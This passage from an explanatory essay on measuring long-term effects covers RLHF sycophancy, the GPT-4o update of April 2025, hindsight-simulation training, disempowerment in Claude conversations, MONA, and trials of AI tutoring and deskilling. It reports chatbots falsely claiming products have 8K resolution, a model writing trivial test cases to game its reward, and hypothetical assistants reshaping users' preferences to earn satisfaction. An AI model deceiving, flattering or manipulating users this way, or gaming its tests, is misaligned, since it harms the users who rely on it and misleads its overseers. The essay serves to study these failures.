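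The experiment shows how far the New York comparison is off in third grade, and this can be used to correct the eighth-grade result. In the simplest version, with straight lines,

corrected eighth-grade effect = −0.183 + b × (0.181 + 0.087)

where $b$ is the number of extra points in eighth grade that go with one extra point in third grade, among children in classes of the same size. The corrected effect is positive if $b$ is above 0.68. Athey and colleagues' full method does not require straight lines, and it also gives a positive effect of small classes in New York.

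Here, *latent unconfoundedness* replaces the surrogacy assumption. It requires that any hidden reasons children were put into small classes affect eighth-grade scores only through third-grade scores. This would fail if schools gave small classes to children from unsettled homes and the harm from those homes appeared only in adolescence. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) drops this assumption and uses several early measures as clues to the hidden causes that continue to affect outcomes.

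Another explanation for the contradiction is that small classes really did have different effects in New York and Tennessee. Athey and colleagues assume the effects were the same, but the data can't show whether that is true.

*Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Chen and Ritzwoller, 2022) describes the two methods and derives the most precise estimate each allows.

| | Surrogate index | Correction using treated people in the old records |
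|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the old records | Not needed | Needed |
| Effects that bypass the early measures | Bias the forecast | Allowed |
| Hidden reasons for getting the treatment | Not an issue if the new experiment is randomised | May affect the final outcome only through the early measures |
| Suitable for | A new treatment whose effects pass through known early measures | A treatment that people have already used for years |

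The second method is clearly better at detecting harm that the early measures miss, because the people in the old records have already lived with the treatment and its side effects. But an AI company with a new model has no such records, so it has to use the surrogate index and assume that the early measures still predict the later ones with the new tutor. The second method could work for an older tool that some schools bought and others did not, provided the schools recorded who used it.

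Both methods need the same early measures in the experiment and in the old records, and ordinary records are often crude. A school may have kept only one routine test score per student, which is too rough to capture why some students got extra help. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (Kawato, 2026) studies this case for treatments that appear in the old records. It recommends that the new experiment give the same routine test, marked in the same way, along with a more detailed assessment. The evaluator can then learn from the experiment how the two scores relate and use that to correct the old records. The correction works only if the detailed assessment distinguishes no more levels of ability than the routine score can.

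Kawato tried this on Job Corps, a US training programme, using data from a randomised study that let him check his estimates against the true effect. They were closer to it than those from competing methods. However, the data contradicted one of the method's assumptions, that among people with similar earnings in the third year, the number of weeks worked is unrelated to earnings in the fourth. Without that assumption, the data were consistent with either a gain or a loss. They indicated a gain only when he added the assumption that people in a higher earnings category later do at least as well as those in a lower one.

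## 2022 to 2026: language models trained on immediate approval

An economist uses a surrogate index to choose among existing job programmes, whereas a developer who trains a language model on people's ratings uses the surrogate to create the policy itself. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of assistants trained this way, and human feedback is still central to how companies train chatbots. If the feedback comes right after each answer, training favours whatever pleases people at that moment, whether or not it helps them later.

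### When the measure becomes the target

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

Suppose a user's rating of an answer is the sum of how useful the advice is and how much it flatters her. In ordinary answers, the two vary independently, each with an SD of one point. The correlation between ratings and usefulness is then 0.71, and an answer rated one point higher is on average half a point more useful. Anyone who picks the highest-rated of several ordinary answers will usually get better advice.

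RLHF can lead the model to produce answers unlike ordinary ones. Each step makes highly rated answers a little more likely, and a point of flattery raises the rating as much as a point of usefulness. If flattery is easier to produce, the model gradually becomes more flattering. Suppose training adds 4 points of flattery at the expense of 2 points of usefulness. Ratings rise by 2 points, so we would forecast from the old link that usefulness has risen by 1 point, when it has fallen by 2. Training has broken comparability, because a high rating now goes with a different kind of answer.

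Machine learning researchers call this *reward hacking*. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define it as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it, and give sycophancy as an example. They expect the gap between what people reward and what people want to matter more as training methods improve, because the improved methods will be better at finding answers where the two differ.

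### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thought the signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

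Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations, which generally looked good, and an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

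By Sunday 27 April, the company could see from early use and feedback that it had made a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its first public explanation, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, but those ratings had also helped train the model. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them. Independent evidence requires a measure that played no part in training.

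The account is OpenAI's own and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. OpenAI withdrew the update too soon for anyone to learn whether it had lasting effects on users. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over such behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

### Rating advice before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues reproduced the problem in an experiment where they could measure the damage. Their explanation is that someone who rates advice straight away is rating her own prediction of how things will turn out, and the advice has just influenced that prediction. They call the result the *foresight value*. In simplified form,

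$$\text{foresight value} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s), \qquad \text{hindsight value} = \sum_s w(s)\,U(s)$$

Each $s$ is a way the world might be, and $U(s)$ is how well the user's decision would turn out for her in that case. She assigns the probabilities $b(s)$ after talking to the chatbot. The probabilities $w(s)$ come from a source that the chatbot's answer can't affect. The chatbot can still change the hindsight value by changing her decision, but not by changing how she expects it to turn out.

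Take a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, in a shop that has none. Buying a suitable television would be worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot falsely tells her that one model has 8K and she is 90% sure it is right, the purchase has a foresight value of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

An honest answer leads her to buy nothing, which is worth 0. Immediate ratings therefore reward the lie. Once the television arrives, the lie is worth −1 and the honest answer is still worth 0, so a rating given then would reward honesty.

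Liang and colleagues' method, *hindsight simulation*, lets the rater see simulated consequences of a conversation instead of waiting for real ones. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, another language model generates what happens next, and the rater then judges the conversation.

They tried it on a shopping task with ten types of product. The chatbot could see a table of three items, each with a price and eight features, but the customer could not and had to ask. Some entries were missing, so the honest answer was sometimes that the chatbot didn't know. The researchers scored each customer's result as

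$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if she buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the item fails her requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{price of the cheapest suitable item}}{\text{price she paid}} & \text{if the item is suitable} \end{cases}$$

A customer who pays $1,500 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 scores 0.67.

They trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. In one version the rater judged right after the customer's decision, and in the other the rater first learned something about how the purchase had turned out. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

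| Training method | When the rater judged | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Satisfaction rose steadily during training on immediate ratings, while utility fell. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement and would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two items had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained with hindsight said none of the items had it.

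DPO learns from a fixed set of compared answers. PPO has the model write new answers during training and scores them with a reward model, so the model has more chances to find an answer that pleases the rater for the wrong reason. Goodhart's law would predict the greater loss under PPO, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

### What real shoppers did

The raters in those experiments were language models. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked about the items, decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the item.

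| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by immediate ratings would have judged them about equal. The ratings differed by 0.05 points, and with about 100 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.14. Once the same people knew what they had bought, their opinions of the two chatbots differed sharply.

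Among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have done better. Among people who used the other one, the researchers found no significant link. That may be the clearest sign of Goodhart's law in the study, because the ratings seem to have lost their value as evidence in just the group whose chatbot had learned to maximise them. (With so few people, the study could have missed a weak link.)

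The models were small even for their time, and simulated raters supplied all the training data. The human participants spent no money of their own. The outcome was also easy to simulate, since the table of features shows whether a television has 8K resolution. For the AI study helper, the simulator would have to forecast the result of an exam a year away, which would require existing knowledge of whether worked solutions or hints teach more.

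Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes need not give the chatbot an incentive to deceive, because the chatbot's answer doesn't influence them. When they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own small model, PPO still reached a utility of 0.12. But the simulator's mistakes can still do damage. If it wrongly predicts that students learn most from worked solutions, training will reliably produce version A.

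The simulation also has to run far enough into the future. The theory weights each period at a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, so after the rater has seen $n$ periods, later ones can account for at most a share $\gamma^n of the total at stake. If each month counts for 90% of the previous one, a rater who sees a year could still be missing 28% of the total (0.9¹²). Most of the outcome of a purchase is known within days, but a habit of relying on an AI helper might do little harm in the first year and much more afterwards.

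### Thumbs-up for conversations that may do harm

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to find out what real users reward. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers looked for *disempowerment*, which they define as leaving a user with less accurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't really her own, or actions that conflict with her values. A transcript rarely shows whether this happened, so they mostly measured the potential for it. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that her colleagues are spying on her, call a partner "toxic", or write a break-up message for the user to send word for word.

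A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. On a test set, over 95% of its labels were within one severity level of a human's. Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

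Those conversations had no ratings, so the researchers used a separate set of 563,612 that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of these a thumbs-up. For each of the three types of disempowerment, the rate was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for it, and this pattern was consistent across topics.

The ratings changed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened:

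| Type of disempowerment | Thumbs-up rate when there was only potential | Thumbs-up rate when it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Distorted value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Distorted actions | Above average | Well below average |

The low ratings in the last two rows may overstate how much hindsight improves users' judgement. The researchers often recognised these cases by the user's regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. Some users, for example, had sent a message that Claude wrote, seen it go badly and come back to say "it wasn't me". The figures would omit anyone who sent a similar message, was hurt by the result and never returned to the conversation.

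The first row is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to rely on hindsight ratings, because these ratings can detect only harm that a person has noticed and connects with the advice. Users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases had ended relationships or confronted people because of them, stayed satisfied, and most still held the beliefs. A shopper finds out that her television lacks 8K, but someone who believes she is under surveillance may take each new event as confirmation, so asking her again in a year might produce an even higher rating. The men in the Cambridge-Somerville study likewise praised their counsellors thirty years later.

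This evidence does not prove that people prefer disempowering answers. Users who press the thumbs buttons may not be typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People in a personal crisis may also be more grateful for help than people with a spreadsheet problem, though the consistency across topics counts against this explanation.

The share of rated conversations that got a thumbs-up also rose, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Over roughly the same period, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment increased too. Someone tracking only the ratings would have seen steady improvement and missed this change. The researchers can't say what caused the increase in disempowerment potential, which may reflect changes in who gives feedback or in what people are willing to discuss.

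Developers don't have to train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering answers changed little. So a more careful reward signal may avoid the push towards such answers that raw ratings would create, but this one did little to reduce them.

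Some of those judgements are debatable. In one prompt, a tired user who had not eaten by 1 p.m. asked the assistant to "just decide for me". Both answers compared in the paper told the user to eat first. The preference model scored the answer that gave plain orders higher than the one that handed the decision back. The researchers' grader counted the orders as disempowering, though many people would call them helpful. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, in which case collecting ratings at a better time would not remove the preference.

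### Asking again two days later

Claude's thumbs data contain one rating per conversation, so they can't show whether someone later changed their mind. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension to collect two ratings. It prompted people to rate a chatbot's response soon after a conversation about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework. It then scanned their email for a message on the same topic that shared many of the same words, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about a trip. When it found one, it displayed the old conversation and prompted them to say whether they would now rate the response differently.

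Eight people used it for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations and got second ratings for 71, on average 44 hours after the first.

| Rating | Times revised up | Times revised down | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

In each row, most changes were unfavourable. The p-values are surprisingly weak for such lopsided counts, since 29 independent changes that were equally likely to go up or down would almost never all go down. But a few participants probably account for many of the changes, and one person's repeated answers are not independent evidence. Only the result for trust is significant at the 5% level, and it would not remain significant after the simple correction for five tests, which requires a p-value below 0.01.

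The participants' explanations are more informative than the statistics. One had relied on ChatGPT to tell colleagues about a workplace policy, "like, 100%", before a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe, found parts of it confusing and needed YouTube to finish the meal. Participants also revised scores upward. One raised a response's scores for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers for a school project.

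A related email doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice, and the study had no objective measure of how things turned out. Participants may have judged the advice more harshly because they now knew the answer. The repeated questions also changed how people thought. One participant said they had made her more wary of the chatbot's constant agreement. If the first ratings were near the top of the five-point scale, they had more room to fall than to rise.

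Two days is too short for most outcomes that matter, as the researchers acknowledge. Chatbot trials lasting several weeks have also measured loneliness and dependence. The extension is still a practical way to collect hindsight ratings once people have something new to judge by, and a developer could run it on thousands of users. It would share the weakness in the Claude data, because people whose beliefs had changed for the worse might see no reason to revise their ratings.

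### Rewarding a model for later satisfaction

Training on later ratings, the obvious remedy if immediate ones mislead, could make things worse. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain how in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A model can earn a high later rating by serving the person well or by changing her so that she is easier to satisfy.

In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than constantly encouraging them to eat well. It therefore helps Alice stop worrying and order fast food. She ends up truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

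A second example shows how the length of time matters. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one he sees costs the system 100 points. It also turns him into a believer, who gives 100 points for each one after that. If showing him nothing scores zero, then over $H$ steps

total from showing conspiracy theories = −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

If Bob is converted, his total reward is −100 over one step, zero over two, and positive over three or more. A system that maximises his total reward over three or more steps will therefore convert him, because more steps give it time to make up for the initial loss.

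Judging everything by the person's original wishes doesn't solve the problem. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when training starts, the system will keep feeding them to him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which version of a person's preferences should count. Each either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that it would have the AI do nothing in many situations. They also warn that shortening the time horizon removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

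Liang and colleagues' shopping task avoids this difficulty because the customer's requirement, 8K resolution, is the same before and after she talks to the chatbot. Advice about health, relationships or politics has no such fixed requirement.

### The case for short-horizon approval

Farquhar and colleagues propose that developers reward each step only for how good it looks to an informed overseer at the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an AI system to maximise the sum of current and future rewards:

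$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

A step can therefore pay off because of what it makes possible later, even if nobody understands how. Under their method, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA), training adjusts each step $t$ using only

$$r_t + a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how much the step will help later. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer understands and approves. An AI tutor trained on satisfaction at the end of the year might learn to lower students' ambitions in October so that they feel content in June. Under MONA, lowering them would earn nothing in October unless an overseer thought it was a good idea.

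In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then the program itself, and earned rewards for correct test cases and for code that passed them. Ordinary training led it to write test cases so simple that almost any code would pass. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. This was a small task with only two steps, and the other experiments used another two-step task and a simple grid game.

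MONA does not eliminate sycophancy. A flattering answer can win approval in a single step, so the problem remains if the overseer is a user pressing thumbs-up. The method also rules out strategies that work well for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues think this drawback is too great for current systems, whose risks they consider limited, and recommend only that MONA be studied for much more capable ones.

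They also found that the problem can return if the overseer's approval depends on what happened after the step. Hindsight training does not necessarily conflict with this finding, because Liang and colleagues use a simulated outcome, which is closer to a forecast than to a real result. A forecast based on several early measures could also inform the overseer's judgement, as long as someone had checked it against older data.

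### Checking a model and training it

These objections apply mainly to training on slow outcomes. A developer can also use slow outcomes as a check. It trains two versions in the usual way, follows the people who use each, and keeps the version that leaves its users better off. Neither version was rewarded for the later result, so neither has had a chance to learn tricks that raise it. Attrition or a badly chosen outcome can still distort the check, as in any long study.

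Repeatedly checking versions against the same measure gradually turns into training on it. If a company tests many equally good versions, chance will make some look better than others. On average, the winner of two will look 0.56 standard errors better than it is, and the winner of a hundred 2.5. If the versions also differ in how well they exploit some flaw in the measure, choosing the winner favours those that exploit it most. A company that tests many versions therefore needs a new group of users, and preferably a second outcome, to confirm its final choice.

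If every version of a model has learned to please, a follow-up study can only pick the least harmful one. Sharma and colleagues call for research on training that takes long-term outcomes into account. One cautious way is to have people read the follow-up results, work out which behaviours helped and reward those. If students learned more when a helper gave hints before solutions, the developer could reward giving hints first. The model would then learn from a conclusion that people understand and can dispute, as MONA requires. Each lesson would need only one long study instead of a new exam for every training update.

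A student's mark on an unaided exam is a safer training target than her hindsight rating, because an AI system can raise her satisfaction by changing what she wants, and her mark doesn't depend on that. But a system trained directly on exam marks might drill students for that exam, as some of the Air Force Academy's calculus professors may have done. The school would need a different test, given later, to find out.

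## 2024 to 2026: trials of AI help that tested people afterwards without it

Since 2024, researchers have run the kind of trial that the school with two study helpers would need, though none of the trials below waited a year for the exam. The researchers randomly choose some people to use an AI system for a practice session or a course, then test everyone without it, including a comparison group that never had it.

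The comparison group matters more than the drop in scores when the AI goes. Suppose students with a helper score 90 on practice problems and then 60 on an unaided test, while students without one score 65 both times. The fall from 90 to 60 only shows that the helper had been doing part of the work. Its effect on learning is

effect on unaided skill = 60 − 65 = −5 marks

If the comparison group had scored 55 on the test, AI help would have improved learning despite the same 30-mark fall. The result also depends on what the comparison students did instead of using AI, since an hour with a good teacher is harder to beat than an hour with a textbook.

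### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran such a trial with nearly a thousand high school students. It took place in about 50 classes at one large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, according to Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The trial covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, students had an ordinary lesson, practised, and then took an exam on problems closely matching the practice ones, with no laptop, book or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

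During practice, one group had only the textbook and their notes. A second group could also use GPT Base, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had hidden instructions, written with teachers, to give hints instead of answers. These also contained the correct solutions.

| Compared with the textbook group | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
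|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with the AI | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam score, without it | 17% lower | About the same |
| What students believed | That they had learned as much | That they had done better |

(These are relative differences. If the textbook group averaged 60 marks on the exam, 17% lower would be about 50.)

A school choosing by practice scores would have preferred either chatbot to the textbook. Asking the students would not have helped much, because they noticed neither the harm from GPT Base nor the lack of benefit from GPT Tutor. UMass Amherst describes a milder case, in which an instructor allowed AI in one of two sections. The section with AI rated the course significantly higher, but exam scores were about the same. With only two sections, the higher ratings could easily have had another cause.

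According to the chat records, most students asked GPT Base for the answer, and it was right only 51% of the time. They may have learned less because they skipped the practice or because they copied its mistakes. The trial can't separate the two, even by comparing GPT Base with GPT Tutor, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and made fewer errors. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so if errors caused most of the harm, the result would have little bearing on chatbots in 2026.

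### Giving up sooner

Later experiments removed the chatbot's errors. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online volunteers a newer model, GPT-5, with each problem and its solution already in its instructions, so anyone who typed "answer?" got a correct answer. They then removed the chatbot without warning after about ten minutes and gave everyone three more problems to work on alone.

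The researchers let participants skip problems and told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. They therefore treated skipping as a measure of persistence, separate from ability.

| Task | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group / comparison group | Skipped: AI group / comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
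| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The losses in problems solved were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. All three are statistically significant, and so are the differences in skipping except the one in the second experiment.

The first result is too large because the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. They meant to exclude people who couldn't do fractions, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying. It removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group (26%) and only 6 of the 191 with AI (3%), so more of the weakest people stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers used a short test before anyone had the AI, and removed a similar share of both groups. The loss was then less than half as large, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.36 SD.

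The researchers also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mainly took answers from it solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. These results, like those of the Turkish trial, are consistent with hints being safe and answers not, but they don't establish it, because people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot. The 37 who said they never used it solved 89%, far more than the comparison group, although neither group had any help. They were probably better at fractions or keener to begin with, even though the short test at the start found no significant differences. Some of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who took answers may have the same cause.

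Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so that working alone then feels slower and harder than before. If this happened every day, a student might practise less and less, and a small effect on persistence could become a large one on skill. But the effect might also wear off by the next morning, and the researchers say they don't know whether it lasts even hours. Their participants also earned the same few dollars whether they tried or not.

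*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar result for programmers doing a more realistic task. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two small jobs using a code library that was new to them, with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD. With about 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average.

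All of these tests took place in the same session as the help, and tests that early can rank two methods wrongly, as they did in Roediger and Karpicke's memory experiments. André Barcaui's randomised trial, *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), assigned 120 undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5% and the others 68.5%. However, only 85 of the students took the test, so attrition could easily have distorted the comparison.

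### Two field trials with opposite results

In a laboratory, researchers can make sure people have the AI in front of them while they work, but schools can only offer it. Two large trials published in 2026 show how much this difference affects how to interpret a result.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy that asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The researchers randomly chose one or two grades in each of 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. For two school years, students in those grades who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included some practice software without a chatbot.

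*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the other trial, at the University of Maryland. The researchers studied a tutor that draws on each course's own materials, and randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses in autumn 2025.

| | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Middle-school students behind in mathematics | 2,379 undergraduates in many subjects |
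| Who used the AI | 96% at least once, but most of them rarely | About 15% at least once |
| How it usually replied | Hints and questions | Direct answers |
| Outcome | District mathematics test each term | Final course grade |
| Effect of access | +0.06 SD a year, about +0.08 in the second year | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course; −0.29 SD overall |

The Tennessee gain is small but fairly believable. Oreopoulos and Low registered the study in advance and used a standard test that the district gives to everyone. They also included students who had left the remedial sessions. Students leave once their scores improve, so a study of only those who remained would have left out the students whom the programme had helped most. They estimate that a full year of active participation would raise scores by 0.14 SD, at a cost of about $15 per student.

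But Khanmigo may have contributed little of that gain. The students spent about 30 extra minutes a week practising on Khan Academy, and the gain is about what other research would predict from the extra practice alone. The median student sent Khanmigo no messages on two thirds of the days they practised, and sent one after a mistake in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made one. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but there was no detectable change in the message records.

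So the trial supports the whole package of scheduled practice, software and tutor, but it can't show that talking to an AI tutor helps, because the students hardly talked to it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly in an experiment with more than 6,000 students in the same district. It randomised access to a tutor and whether students had to use it after a mistake. The help made students more likely to get the next question right, but the benefit on a short test a week later was small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

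### How could a tool that few people used lower grades?

The Maryland result would be alarming if it held up, because a fall of 0.37 SD would move an average student to about the 36th percentile. The estimated loss for first-generation students (the first in their families to go to university) was more than twice that for other students. Participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was also 0.90 SD lower in the courses with the tutor.

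The education researcher Brendan Bartanen doubts that the tutor caused the large negative effect. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), he points out that few students used the tutor, and about 40% of those who did had only one session. Only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students instead of giving them answers. With so little use, he would expect an effect near zero, and he thinks a reader could reasonably dismiss the result on those grounds alone.

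The formula from Tennessee's preschool lottery shows how strong this objection is. If access affected grades only through use of the tutor, then even the smaller estimate implies

effect of using it = −0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ −1.9 SD

An average student would fall to about the 3rd percentile, often after a single session. That is not credible, so if the effect is real, most of it must have come about in some other way. The researchers say readers should consider the wider use of AI at the university. For example, students may have taken an official chatbot as a sign that AI was welcome and turned to ChatGPT instead. Instructors who expected the tutor to answer questions may also have changed how they ran their courses, although nobody has shown that either of these things happened.

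Chance is another explanation. The trial had thousands of students but only 30 instructors, and everyone in a section shares an instructor's teaching and marking. Suppose instructors' average grades typically vary by 0.4 SD for reasons unrelated to AI. The gap between two groups of 15 would then typically be off by about

$$0.4 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{15} + \tfrac{1}{15}} \approx 0.15 \text{ SD}$$

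Matching instructors who teach the same course should reduce this error, but using only exact matches also leaves fewer instructors in the analysis. In the full sample, the loss of 0.29 SD is significant only at the 10% level. The abstract published in October 2026 with *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, another version of the paper, gives only the stronger figure, not this one.

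A final grade is also a poor measure of what students can do without AI, because it can include homework done with AI and the instructor who awards it knows which group the class is in. The most useful finding for Maryland may be that 85% of the students ignored the tool. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university was still holding off on a wider release in October 2026.

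Low use is common in such trials. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. Nearly half of the children assigned to use it on their own never did, although the schools had set aside time for it. Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also compared heavier and lighter users of a mathematics tutor called Goblins, which an Arizona district offered to 6,000 students. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less. But the keener users might have done better anyway, as Barshay (2026) points out in *Same researcher, opposite results*. To measure the effect of using a tutor, an evaluator has to randomise something that changes use, such as whether students must consult it after a mistake.

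### Endoscopists before and after AI

Professionals already have a skill they could lose, while students are still acquiring one. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. This rate is itself a surrogate for later bowel cancer, which is less likely in patients of doctors with higher rates.

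*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, reports on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The date of each examination then determined whether the doctor used the AI, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

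Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. If the AI caused it, a few months of part-time use reduced the doctors' unaided detections by about a fifth.

But nobody randomised which doctors got the AI, and a before-and-after comparison attributes everything else that changed to it as well. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres also did many more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, 1,382 in three months against 795, and busier doctors may look less carefully. A group of similar centres without AI would have helped. The effect of the AI would then be

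(change at centres with AI) − (change at centres without it)

If detection at the other centres had fallen by 4 points over the same months, only 2 of the 6 points could be attributed to the AI. The study gives a good reason to run a trial in which some doctors start using AI later than others, but it is weak evidence that AI makes doctors worse.

### How long each study waited

A study's length can mislead readers about what it measured. A two-year study may test people the day after two years of using AI, which shows whether effects build up, or two years after an hour of use, which shows whether effects last.

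| Study | Time with the AI | Delay before the test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Part of four lessons | None: same lesson |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues | About 10 minutes | None: same session |
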